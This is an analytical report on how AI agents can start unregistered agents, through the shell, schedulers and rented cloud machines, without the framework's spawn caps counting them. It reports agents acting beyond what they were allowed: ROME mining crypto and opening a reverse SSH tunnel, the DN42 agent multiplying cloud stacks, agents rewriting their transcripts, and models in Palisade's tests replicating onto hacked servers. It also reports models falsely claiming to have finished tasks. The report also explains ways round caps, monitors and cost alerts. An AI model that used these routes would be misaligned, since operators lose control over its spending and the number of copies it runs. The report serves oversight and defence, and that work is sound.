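The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection made from inside a network that can give an outside machine a way back in. The team called this the most striking instance. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. The team responded by creating training examples of safe behavior, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the team also tightened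 ROME's restrictions.

The incident is good evidence that an agent can use computing resources for a purpose nobody assigned. The model, ROME, wasn't exceptional. It solved 57.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and current models are far more capable. The incident also shows why it helps to keep a record outside the framework. Alibaba's sandbox software had its own rules for network access, but the first warning came from the cloud firewall.

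The mining is much weaker evidence about spawning agents. A mining program doesn't call a model, so the mining left N unchanged. The same processors could have run a model, but the team didn't report that the agent used them that way. The team also didn't say how many episodes there were, so we can't estimate a rate. The behavior appeared during training, and later training may have removed it.

It is unclear why the agent acted this way. The team called the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked them to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that certain things, such as resources, are useful to an AI whatever its final goal. Live Science described the mining as a side effect of training, not a conscious choice, and suggested that the training data might have included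 material about it.

The resource explanation would be stronger if the agent had some use for the coins. One is conceivable, since cryptocurrency gives agents a way to exchange funds and set up businesses, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points out. But the Alibaba team didn't report any attempt to spend the proceeds. The incident counts against the claim that models never take resources unasked, though it doesn't show how often they would use those resources to run more agents.

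### Why good behavior doesn't set a maximum

Suppose models very rarely try to create unregistered agents, and each run independently has a probability p of producing one. The probability that at least one of n runs does so is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, a company that makes a thousand runs has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one unregistered agent.

The total number of unregistered agents depends on how many others each one starts on average, a number we can call m. If m is below 1, one unregistered agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − m) agents, counting itself, which is two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. If m stays at 1 or above, the average has no finite limit, at least until money or hardware runs out. Even when the average is two, some cases will be much larger. An instruction such as "split this up among helpers", passed from each agent to the next,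 could push m above 1 for one task while it stays near zero for all the others.

Tests of behavior can lower the estimate of p, but they can't set an upper limit on it. Li and colleagues ran each of their tests with a real model five times, and noted that five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An agent that behaved well all five times might therefore misbehave in as many as 43 percent of runs.

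A model's behavior also varies with the framework it runs in. Li and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model in three frameworks and recorded whether it contacted a machine on the internal network. It did so in five of five runs in Codex, one of five in Gemini CLI and none in Claude Code. Yet a shell command could reach that machine in all three, so the lack of contact in Claude Code came from the model's behavior. Li and colleagues also attributed other unused gaps to the model's behavior, "not a mechanism". An operator who changes the model, its prompt or its tools may therefore change the number of unregistered agents even if the cap stays the same.

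## Starting agents from the shell, at once or on a schedule

Almost every coding agent has a shell, which is a tool for starting programs. The shell reads a line of text, runs the program that the line names and returns its output. The program could list the files in a folder, run a project's tests or open another agent session. The shell runs all three in the same way, and the framework's spawn cap does not apply to any of them.

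### What a child process inherits

A process is a running program, along with its memory and open files. On Linux and macOS, a process usually starts another in two steps. The kernel copies the process, and the copy then loads a different program. The original is called the parent, and the copy is called the child.

Because the child begins as a copy, it has nearly everything its parent had. It runs as the same user, so it can open the same files. It also gets a copy of the parent's environment variables, which may include the API key the parent uses to reach a model. If the framework instead keeps a saved login in the user's home folder, the child can read that too. An agent that opens a second session from its shell therefore doesn't need to steal or request a credential. A parent can pass on less, for example by leaving the key out of the child's environment, but only if someone programs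 it to.

Li and colleagues found no such separation in coding agents, where every command, subagent and connected tool server inherits the credentials. They asked a real model to read a secret from another process's environment. The model printed the secret in all five runs in Codex and in four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, but the framework did nothing to stop the model from reading it.

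*Quine* (2026) describes a system in which every agent is an ordinary process, so agents inherit from one another in this way. A child gets its own assignment, along with its parent's environment variables and context history. The parent can keep working or wait for the child to finish. An agent whose context window is filling up can save its progress and load a fresh copy of its program into the same process, which gives it an empty context. Because its context is new, this is arguably a new agent. That would raise the total number of agents started by one, but the number running would stay the same, and a list of processes would show no difference.

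A framework could store the current depth in an environment variable, which a session opened from the shell would inherit. This might catch many accidental breaches of a depth limit. But a parent process decides what environment its child receives, so the count stays correct only if every program in the chain passes it on. Environment variables also pass only from parent to child, so they could give two sessions with the same parent the correct depth, but not the number of other sessions at that depth. A cap on the number of agents running, or on the total started, needs a shared record that every new agent updates.

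When a parent process exits, the kernel assigns its surviving children to another process, usually the first one started at boot, and they keep running. Many ordinary programs rely on this, including web servers started from a terminal and left running. Claude Code allows something similar. According to Anthropic, a background subagent can leave a shell command running after its own turn ends, and Claude Code notifies the subagent when the command finishes. If that command is another agent session rather than, say, a test suite, the subagent stops and frees one of the 20 slots while the session it opened keeps working. R goes down by one and the number of unregistered agents doesn't change.

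### One tool call, many agents

When a model runs a shell command, the framework records a single tool call with the command and its output. If the command runs a script that starts 200 agents, waits for them to finish and prints one line saying that the work is complete, the transcript contains one call and one line of output, just as it would if the script had sorted a list of names.

If the model wrote the script during the same session, the transcript probably includes it, and a person who reads it could work out what it does. But the script may not show how many agents it starts, because that can depend on something outside the script, such as how many files were in a folder when it ran. The transcript may also be unreliable. Li and colleagues found that in the most permissive mode, agents in Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own transcripts.

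An agent can run as a separate process and still be registered. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how this works in Pi, a small agent whose core has no spawning tool. An example extension of about 1,000 lines adds one, which starts every subagent as its own operating system process. The parent tracks each subagent it starts by reading its output stream to follow its progress and add up its costs. One call can start up to eight subagents, with four running at a time.

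Pi's extension has no depth counter, so if the children load it too, eight subagents could start 64 more, and those could start 512. The top-level parent would have information about only the eight it started, unless the children included their own subagents in their reports.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses

The best-documented case of one shell call starting many agents is a legitimate one. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) describes a framework that does this to answer questions about documents too long for one context window. One example document has 1,772 labeled entries spread over 536,000 tokens. An ordinary coding agent tends to handle such a document by writing a script that searches for text patterns, which is quick but fails when understanding each entry requires reading it. Recursive language models, an earlier approach, split the document and send each piece to a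 model, but those model calls have no tools.

Their framework gives the pieces to full agents, each with its own context window and workspace, that can read and write files, run commands and search the web. The parent agent first inspects the document to see how much work there is. For one to five entries, it calls the spawning tool directly. For more, it writes a script that creates a task for each entry or group of entries, and runs the script through its shell. The script starts all the subagents in parallel. Each subagent writes its result to a file, and the script combines the results. The parent receives only the combined output, after the last subagent has finished, and never sees the subagents' reasoning or tool calls.

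Model providers restrict how many tools a model can call in one turn, which limits how many subagents it can start through tool calls. A script that starts subagents from its own process makes no such calls, so the limit doesn't apply. Lumer and colleagues write that this path "bypasses the per-turn cap" and can scale to thousands of subagents.

The standing instructions tell the parent to write a script when it has many independent subtasks, and they let the model decide how many subagents to use. Users who install this framework want large numbers of agents, so nobody is evading a limit here. The example shows that starting agents from a script works in practice, with ordinary programming tools and with models that are now old.

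Lumer and colleagues tested the framework on 199 samples of 1,000 to 4 million tokens from Oolong-Synthetic, which tests whether a model can combine information from across a long document. With GPT-5 throughout, the framework scored 81.36 percent. The best earlier result with the same model was 71.75 percent, from a Codex-style coding agent, and recursive language models had scored 64.38 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain over the coding agent is 4.2 to 14.8 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the framework scored 89.77 percent.

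The average gain looks solid, but its source is less clear. Lumer and colleagues did not compare scripts with direct tool calls, or test different depths or numbers of entries per subagent, so the framework's better results than the older agent's don't show that starting subagents from a script was the reason. The results for long documents are also weaker than the average suggests. In four of the five longest size groups, GPT-5 scored below 71.75 percent, although each group had only about 15 samples and the older agent may have done worse on long documents as well. The paper also contradicts itself, saying in one passage that the parent wrote a script for every sample and in another that it answered directly in a few cases.

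Lumer and colleagues' framework lets subagents write scripts and start their own subagents, but it keeps one cap on spawning, a default depth limit of 3, to prevent "unbounded tree growth". The scripts start subagents by calling the framework's own code, which is presumably how the framework can enforce the limit on calls from the shell. A script that started some other agent program would not go through that code.

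The depth limit doesn't restrict how many subagents each agent can start. If it allows three layers, a parent could start 1,772 subagents for the example document. If each of those started five, and each of those started five more, the total would be 1,772 + 8,860 + 44,300 = 54,932. There is no reason to expect this on such a simple task, but the paper describes no limit on concurrent or total subagents that would prevent it.

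The cost has no stated limit either, and Lumer and colleagues didn't measure tokens or running time. If each of 1,772 subagents read only 5,000 tokens, together they would read almost 9 million, about 16 times the length of the document. Lumer and colleagues suggest that caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of text that several requests share, could reduce the cost considerably.

They see the same pattern in Claude Code's dynamic workflows, where a model also writes a program that starts the agents. But Claude Code runs the workflow script in a separate environment, not through the shell, and keeps track of every agent. Anthropic says that users can open a progress view that shows the number of agents in each phase, and can inspect any one of them. In the stricter permission modes, Claude Code also asks for approval before a run and lets the user read the script first. A workflow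 can start hundreds of agents from one script and all of them will be registered, because the count depends on whether the code that starts an agent also reports it.

### Tests of agents as operating systems

The model that Lumer and colleagues tested used the shell because it was instructed to. Li and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of what happens when a tool rejects a request and the shell is still available.

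They started from the idea that coding agents now do much of what an operating system does, such as managing files, starting processes and running background jobs. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in agent software. Only 11 worked in essentially the same way. Another 26, including the starting of processes, existed but relied on the model's cooperation or on a check that an agent can avoid by another route. Another 14 worked differently, and they found no equivalent for the remaining 65, most of which are protections.

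Li and colleagues then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which tested 25 of the mechanisms. In scripted runs, a fixed program issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test whether the framework would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In real-model runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions. Every run took place in a fresh container, and they judged the result by inspecting the container instead of relying on the tool's own report, because one tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the framework had refused.

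The file-writing experiment, in which Gemini CLI's model turned to the shell after its file tool refused, is the closest parallel to a spawn cap. The scripted runs showed that this gap between the file tool and the shell doesn't depend on the model. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, including through a link. In that mode, a shell command could write there in all three frameworks.

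In the stricter modes, Codex's default kernel sandbox blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user for approval. A kernel sandbox restricts the process, whichever tool made the request. An agent can use the shell to get around a check only when the check belongs to another tool.

Subagents had exactly their parents' access in 45 runs, which covered all three frameworks in three permission modes. At least in Claude Code, this is a default that a user can override by defining a subagent with fewer tools. If the operator doesn't change it, subagents get all of the parent's authority, including any it has to start agents from the shell.

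Stopping an agent's work was also unreliable. In all five runs, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its task list, but the process kept running under a new parent. The task's number referred to the shell that had launched the command, not to the command itself. Codex stopped its tasks correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them. If the surviving process were an agent session, the operator would see an empty task list while the agent kept working and spending money. Li and colleagues notified the vendors, so newer versions may behave better.

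Claude Code seems to handle agents it started itself more carefully. According to Anthropic, when a user stops a workflow, the run stays on screen until all its agents' processes have ended, and stopping it again sends those processes another signal. Claude Code also blocks a restart of the workflow while any of the old agents are still running, so that two sets of agents can't run at the same time.

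Li and colleagues looked for six resource-accounting mechanisms inside the agents and found none. Operating systems can provide five of them: limits on what one process uses, limits on what a group of processes uses, disk quotas, network quotas, and records of which process used what. The sixth is a token budget. The missing records are especially relevant to the shell, because without them nothing connects a large bill to the command that caused it. These findings come from documentation and analysis, not experiments, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism they didn't find may still exist.

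Li and colleagues never tested a spawn cap or counted agents. Their real-model runs used a single model, five times per condition, in sessions with no person present. They also chose which mechanisms to test, so the results aren't a random sample. The scripted results depend much less on the model, and they establish that a rule inside one tool doesn't restrict the shell. For spawn caps, the best direct evidence is probably Anthropic's own documentation, where the company states that the limit of 20 blocks only subagents started with the Agent tool. How often a model would use the shell to start more agents after reaching that limit is still unknown. Measuring it would require a task that calls for more agents than the cap allows, and a count of agents from the model provider's log.

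### Agents that start later

A shell command can also schedule an agent to start later. Operating systems include a scheduler, a program that keeps a list of jobs and starts each one at its set time, and several agent frameworks have added their own. Waiting jobs don't count toward a cap on running agents, so an agent could schedule a thousand of them while the count stayed at one.

A scheduled job doesn't always start a new agent. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a feature that repeats a prompt within an existing Claude Code session, for example to check on a slow build. If Claude is busy when a prompt comes due, the prompt waits in a queue. The number of agents stays the same because each prompt runs in the same session. Claude's desktop app, by contrast, checks its scheduled tasks every minute while it is open and starts a new session for each one that is due, so every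 run adds an agent.

The desktop app also limits how often a scheduled task can run, but only when the user sets the schedule in the task creation form. The form rejects any schedule that runs more than once an hour. A user can instead ask Claude to set the schedule, and Anthropic says Claude "isn't held to the once-per-hour limit". Anthropic documents this as a convenience, giving the example of a test suite that runs every 30 minutes. Still, anyone who saw only the form would underestimate how many sessions the app can start.

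Claude Code gives its scheduling tools to teammates in an agent team but not to background subagents. However, background subagents normally keep the shell, so they have whatever access the user has to the operating system's scheduler.

A result from the study of queues, Little's law, gives the number of agents that a regular schedule keeps running:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of agents running, λ is the average rate at which they start, and W is the average time each one runs. Suppose a job starts one agent every 10 minutes and each agent works for 3 hours. Then λ is 6 per hour, so L = 6 × 3 = 18.

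If the job starts its first agent at midnight, it starts the second at 00:10 and the eighteenth at 02:50. The nineteenth starts at 03:00, just as the first finishes, so 18 agents are always running from then on. At 6 agents an hour, the job starts 6 × 24 = 144 agents a day.

| Schedule | Each agent runs for | Running at once | Started per day |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One every hour | 3 hours | 3 | 24 |
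| One every 10 minutes | 3 hours | 18 | 144 |
| One every 10 minutes | 4 hours | 24 | 144 |
| One every minute | 3 hours | 180 | 1,440 |

A schedule that starts a 3-hour agent every 10 minutes keeps 18 agents running at once, so a cap of 20 running agents would never block it, even if the cap covered scheduled agents. A daily cap of 100 starts, counted from midnight, would block it at 16:40, when the 101st agent was due. But both caps may fail to limit the schedule, because each agent it starts is the main agent of a new session with its own counters. If all 18 sessions used their full allowance of 20 subagents, 378 agents (18 × 21) would be running, and no session would have exceeded its cap.

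The number of running agents can also rise without a change to the schedule. If the model provider slows down and the same work takes 4 hours, the schedule that kept 18 agents running will keep 24 running. The law describes long-run averages, so it holds even if some agents finish in minutes and others take all day, but it requires that agents finish. If they all get stuck, the number running grows by 6 every hour and reaches 144 after a day.

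### Jobs that create more jobs

A fixed schedule is fairly easy to control because the number of starts grows in proportion to time, and deleting one entry ends them. Control becomes harder if the agents it starts can also schedule jobs.

In the mildest case, each agent schedules one successor before it finishes. If each agent runs for three hours, eight run each day, but only one at a time, so a cap on the number of running agents never blocks them. There is also no lasting schedule entry that an operator can delete to end the chain, because each agent creates a new one. If an operator stops an agent after it has scheduled its successor, the successor will still start.

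If each agent schedules two successors, the number doubles with every generation. If each agent runs for 3 hours and its successors start as soon as it finishes, the generation that starts after 24 hours has 2⁸ = 256 agents. Repeating jobs grow even faster. If one job starts an agent every 10 minutes, and each agent immediately creates an identical job, the number of jobs doubles every 10 minutes, reaching 64 after one hour and 4,096 after two. Little's law gives no fixed answer in these cases because the rate at which agents start keeps rising.

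Agents could multiply this way by accident. An operator might tell every agent to schedule another one if the work is unfinished when it runs out of time. That is sensible for a single agent, but if several agents share a task and see the same unfinished work, each may schedule a replacement for the whole team. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how likely this is. They confirmed that a task in Claude Code was still scheduled after a session resumed, but it didn't run during the 200 seconds they waited.

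A limit on waiting jobs helps more here than a limit on running agents. The coding agent Qoder allows at most 50 scheduled tasks, and repeating tasks expire after 7 days. The limit of 50 would stop the doubling jobs within about an hour, and the expiry would end a forgotten job that runs every 10 minutes after about 1,000 runs. Neither rule limits how often a task may run, so 50 tasks on a 10-minute schedule could still run a total of 7,200 times a day. Both rules apply only to Qoder's scheduler, so they wouldn't affect a job that an agent scheduled through the operating system.

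An operator may have to look in several places to find every waiting job. Li and colleagues found that agents' long-running background work has no single registry and no single way to shut it down. Qoder saves some tasks in a project file, where they survive a restart, and keeps others only in memory. Claude's desktop app and the operating system each have their own list. After stopping the agents and deleting the jobs, the operator has to check for both again, because a waiting job may start a new agent before it is deleted, and a running agent can schedule more jobs until it is stopped.

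## Renting machines in the cloud

An agent running on one computer will eventually run short of memory or processor time, but it can rent more computers if it has a login to a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and its competitors rent out machines by the hour or the second. They accept orders from programs as well as people, and a spawn cap doesn't apply to these orders.

### From request to bill

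A program rents a machine by sending the cloud provider a short message. The message specifies the type of machine, the region where it should run, how many to start and which image to load. An image is a copy of a disk with an operating system and other software installed. The program signs the message with a credential, which identifies the account to charge and determines what the program may do. If the credential permits the request and the request is within the provider's quotas, the machine usually starts within a few minutes. The provider charges for it until someone sends another message to shut it down.

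A rented machine raises N, the number of agents at work, only if it runs an agent. If the machine's image contains an agent framework and a model login, and its startup instructions include a task, an agent begins work soon after the machine starts. R, the number of agents the orchestrator counts, stays the same because the orchestrator's own framework recorded only a tool call that sent a message. An agent can request fifty machines instead of one by changing a single number in the request.

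An operating system can limit the processes that an agent starts and the memory they use, but these limits don't stop the agent from renting machines in the cloud, because sending the request takes only one small process, which exits when the reply arrives. The rented machines keep running after the agent's session ends or the user closes the laptop. To find them, the operator has to look in the cloud account, perhaps one region at a time. A sandbox without network access would block the request, but it would also block any legitimate cloud work.

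An agent may also be able to use the same credential to pay for its model. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of its rented machines and used them to call Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's model service. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on Haiku, a small Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had enabled every model by default since 2025.

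Nothing in that account suggests that the attackers ran agents, and they may have only resold the model calls. But it shows that one cloud credential can supply both a machine and access to a model, two of the four things needed to run another agent. An attacker would then need only the program and the instruction.

### Templates that multiply machines

Engineers usually set up a large installation by writing a template, a file that lists the machines, networks, storage and permissions the installation needs. The provider then creates everything on the list. AWS calls its template service CloudFormation and each resulting installation a stack. Templates let a team rebuild a system after a failure, or give its testers an exact copy of the system that customers use.

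If a template lists m machines, each machine runs a agents, and someone deploys the template k times as separate stacks, the number of agents rises by

k × m × a

Four deployments of a template with five machines and ten agents per machine would add 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 agents. If each were a Claude Code session with its full 20 subagents, the total would be 4,200.

Deploying a template twice sometimes creates a second set of machines. If the second deployment refers to the existing stack, the provider changes only what differs between the template and what is already running. If it uses a new name, the provider builds another stack beside the old one. An engineer would normally know which to expect, but an agent may not, especially if its record of the earlier deployment has dropped out of its context window. A slow or failed deployment also gives the agent a reason to try again.

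A template can also contain a scaling rule, which adds machines when the existing ones are busy. The number of machines can then grow without further requests from the agent.

### The DN42 agent

In May 2026, an agent repeatedly deployed a template on its user's AWS account, and the user received a bill for $6,531.30. The original report is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practice the techniques that carry traffic across the internet's backbone.

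On 9 May, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user had asked it to join and index the network. The agent asked an administrator to do the registration, because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when the AWS key its user had supplied would expire. DN42's members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

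Members assumed that an index would involve port scanning, or contacting every machine on a network to find out what services it offers. According to Lan Tian's post, scans are fairly common on DN42 and many members don't object to them. By custom, anyone planning a scan announces it on the mailing list, lets members opt out and keeps the rate of requests reasonable.

According to InfoQ, the agent rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across several machines, and small programs that AWS runs on demand. The stated aim was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Any one of the five machines nominally had enough bandwidth for that, and most members of the DN42 network run it on small rented servers. Community members estimated that the job needed only one server costing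 $5 a month.

The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, and each duplicate stack added to the bill. InfoQ doesn't give the number of duplicates. Spread over 24 hours, $6,531.30 comes to about $272 an hour. Renting two H100s, which are powerful graphics processors for AI, costs $5 to $8 an hour. Even at $8 an hour each, the agent's five machines would have cost $40 an hour, or $960 for the day. The duplicate stacks, supporting services and data traffic presumably account for most of the rest.

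DN42's members may have pushed the bill up on purpose. Part of Lan Tian's story is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and AWS charges for egress, the data that leaves its network. Strangers who can talk to an agent may therefore be able to influence how much it spends without access to its account.

The operator made this possible by giving the agent full access to AWS, a deadline and, it seems, no spending limit. The agent's instructions restricted writing code in repositories, which costs nothing, while its AWS key let it rent large machines. The key's expiry date limited how long the agent could spend money, but not how fast. A full week at $272 an hour would have cost about $46,000.

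The operator stopped the agent after about a day, when the charge reached the card, and wrote "the cost too high". AWS later agreed to accept $1,894, a reduction of 71 percent. Providers don't have to grant such reductions, so operators can't count on them. The operator concluded that next time "a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part.

The evidence for these details is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests. Kelly points out on the blog of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, that the details rest on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. The original request is behind a login, and the public archive of the mailing list doesn't contain the message about the bill. One member suspected a scam on the first day and thought the request didn't read like an agent's work. The operator's later appeal for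 donations fits that suspicion, but it also fits someone facing an unexpected bill of $6,500.

If the account is accurate, the agent rented at least ten machines, and nothing on the operator's side limited the number. The agent didn't copy itself. The machines were for network scanning, and nobody has reported that any of them ran a language model. As far as anyone knows, there was only one agent throughout, so a spawn cap of zero would have made no difference. But the provider deploys a template the same way whatever the machines are for. If the agent had decided that the job needed five more agents instead of five scanners, each repeated deployment would have added five more agents.

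### Why the bill arrives late

The DN42 operator and the agency with the $14,000 bill both learned about the spending from card charges. AWS has tools meant to warn customers earlier, but they rely on delayed billing data. InfoQ reports that figures in Cost Explorer, the AWS tool for viewing charges, can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS Budgets, which sends an alert when spending passes a chosen amount, uses the same figures. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, called its budget controls "not very efficient" for this reason and asked for billing closer to real time.

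A day's delay matters little when spending is steady. A person who forgets to shut down a $2-an-hour machine loses about $48 before the alert comes. It matters far more when an agent keeps adding machines. Suppose an agent deploys a template with five machines every hour, and each machine costs $2 an hour. The machines cost $10 in the first hour, $20 in the second and $30 in the third, so the total after n hours is

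10 × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = 5n(n + 1)

dollars. Spending reaches $100 after four hours. If the operator has set an alert at $100 and the figures are 24 hours behind, the alert arrives after 28 hours. By then the agent has spent 5 × 28 × 29 = $4,060, and 140 machines are running.

Lowering the alert threshold hardly helps. An alert set at $10 would arrive after 25 hours, by which time the agent would have spent $3,250. The delay, which the operator can't change, accounts for nearly all of the loss.

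An operator can get a faster warning by watching requests instead of costs. AWS logs an account's requests in CloudTrail, and InfoQ reports that a request to start a machine or call a model appears there within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's case, recommends an alert whenever someone starts a large machine. For the DN42 agent, such an alert could have come before the first duplicate stack.

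This log also records each machine that starts, which the framework doesn't, but it doesn't show how many agents run on each machine.

Even after a prompt alert, the machines keep running until a person or a program shuts them down. At the DN42 agent's average spending rate, an operator who slept through an alert for eight hours would have lost almost $2,200. Quotas and permission rules can instead make the provider refuse a request, so the machine never starts and there is nothing to pay for.

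AWS Budgets can partly address this difference, since an operator can set a budget to impose new restrictions when spending passes the threshold. But this relies on the delayed figures, so a burst of spending can continue for hours before the restrictions take effect. One practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that those hours were long enough to spend the whole $14,000 at the price of Claude models on Bedrock. Blocking new machines also doesn't, by itself, shut down the ones already running.

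### Whether agents can get machines without help

The DN42 agent started with an account that a person had opened and was paying for. Safety researchers have mostly asked whether an agent could find its own machines and keep copies of itself running on them, which is harder. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) called this cluster of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems.

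In 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. It has 20 task families. AISI's announcement lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. AISI tested seven models and charted the results of the best five.

In one family of tasks, the agent signs up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must pass an identity check by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. A third tests whether an agent can install a working copy of itself on another machine and whether that copy can do the same. All the tests ran in a sandbox, and AISI simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies where it could.

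The models did best where they had a clear interface. They could navigate the websites of computing providers, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, usually by submitting a crude drawing of an ID card, but AISI expected newer image generators to change that. The models also had trouble setting up lasting deployments from scratch and getting model weights past realistic defenses.

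The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. AISI scored models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which exceeds 50 percent once p is above about 6.7 percent. A model could therefore score above 50 percent on a task that it fails more than nine times out of ten. An agent that can easily retry may not need a better rate, but a failed attempt to cheat a real identity check might get its account closed.

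Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI found models that claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. AISI also cautions that a model that can do each part might still fail to combine them, though a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate by itself.

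Two of the main obstacles in RepliBench hardly matter to an agent in the DN42 agent's position. The operator has already opened the account, so the agent never faces an identity check. An agent whose model runs on its provider's servers also doesn't need to obtain the weights. The agent still has to rent machines, which models could already do in 2025, and set up software on them that keeps working. A deployment that lasts only a few hours would fail a test of persistence, but it can still multiply the number of agents and the bill.

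According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were still better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI judged that they were then unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Those results are now more than a year old, so they're a poor guide to what current models can't do.

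AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously, and that AISI had seen no evidence of such attempts. This is reassuring about deliberate replication, but less so about the number of agents, because the DN42 agent duplicated its machines during an ordinary, badly planned job, and an agent could duplicate other agents the same way.

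### Palisade's copies on rented machines

Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, using hacked servers instead of rented ones. Each agent had to take control of a server, install a model and an agent framework there, and get the model answering requests. The researchers had deliberately given each server one simple flaw and no other defenses. Each agent received a single prompt telling it to do all this, and no person intervened afterward.

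| Model | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The two Qwen models in the table copied themselves, using their openly available weights. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights aren't public. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at setting up another agent more than self-replication, but that skill matters more to someone counting agents. In the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the success rate in that family rose from 6 to 81 percent.

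Palisade's headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those cuts its success rate by more than half. Refusals do prevent copies, but the researchers found that they varied with the wording of the task, so an operator can't rely on them as a fixed limit.

The experiment also shows agents starting other agents from a shell. With the open-weight models, the first agent was supposed to take control of the server and then start a second agent, with a fresh context window, to do the copying. When it did start one, it opened a new background session from the shell instead of calling a spawning tool, so a spawn cap in the framework would presumably not have counted the second agent. In runs where the first agent had full control of the server, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B started a second agent in 15 of 30 and Qwen3.6-27B in 27 of 28. Both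 models were able to do this when the prompt told them to, but the figures don't show whether they would choose to without that instruction.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third, although each stage had a different target. They then ran one chain on real rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the first machine to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

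Palisade's researchers had rented the four machines themselves and told each agent where to find its next target. They think the main bottleneck outside the lab would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. An agent with a cloud credential avoids that problem because it can rent machines with such processors from a cloud provider, which gives it control of them.

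Money is then the main constraint, but it may be a weak one. The same study puts the price of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, the DN42 operator's $6,531.30 would have paid for about 136 such machines for a day, if the provider's quotas had allowed it. An agent that calls a model over the internet can run on a much cheaper machine but must also pay for the model calls.

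Zhou and Freeman tested copying onto household devices, which don't have to be rented. They expect this copying to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days. By comparison, deploying a template a second time can double a set of rented machines in minutes. They also project that small models, if they keep improving at their historical rate, will be able to complete the whole sequence in simplified tests by the end of 2026. Those tests left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

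### Supplied accounts and simulated providers

| Case | Source of the machines | Cloud provider | Agents on the new machines |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DN42 | The agent rented them with its operator's key | Real | None reported |
| RepliBench | The agent obtained them in some tasks | Simulated where possible | Yes, in some tasks |
| Palisade's four-machine chain | The researchers rented them | Real | Yes |

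None of these cases is known to combine renting real machines with running agents on them. The DN42 agent rented real machines but isn't known to have run agents on them. Palisade's agents ran on real machines, but people had rented the machines for them. In RepliBench, agents attempted both steps, but in separate tasks and often with a simulated provider.

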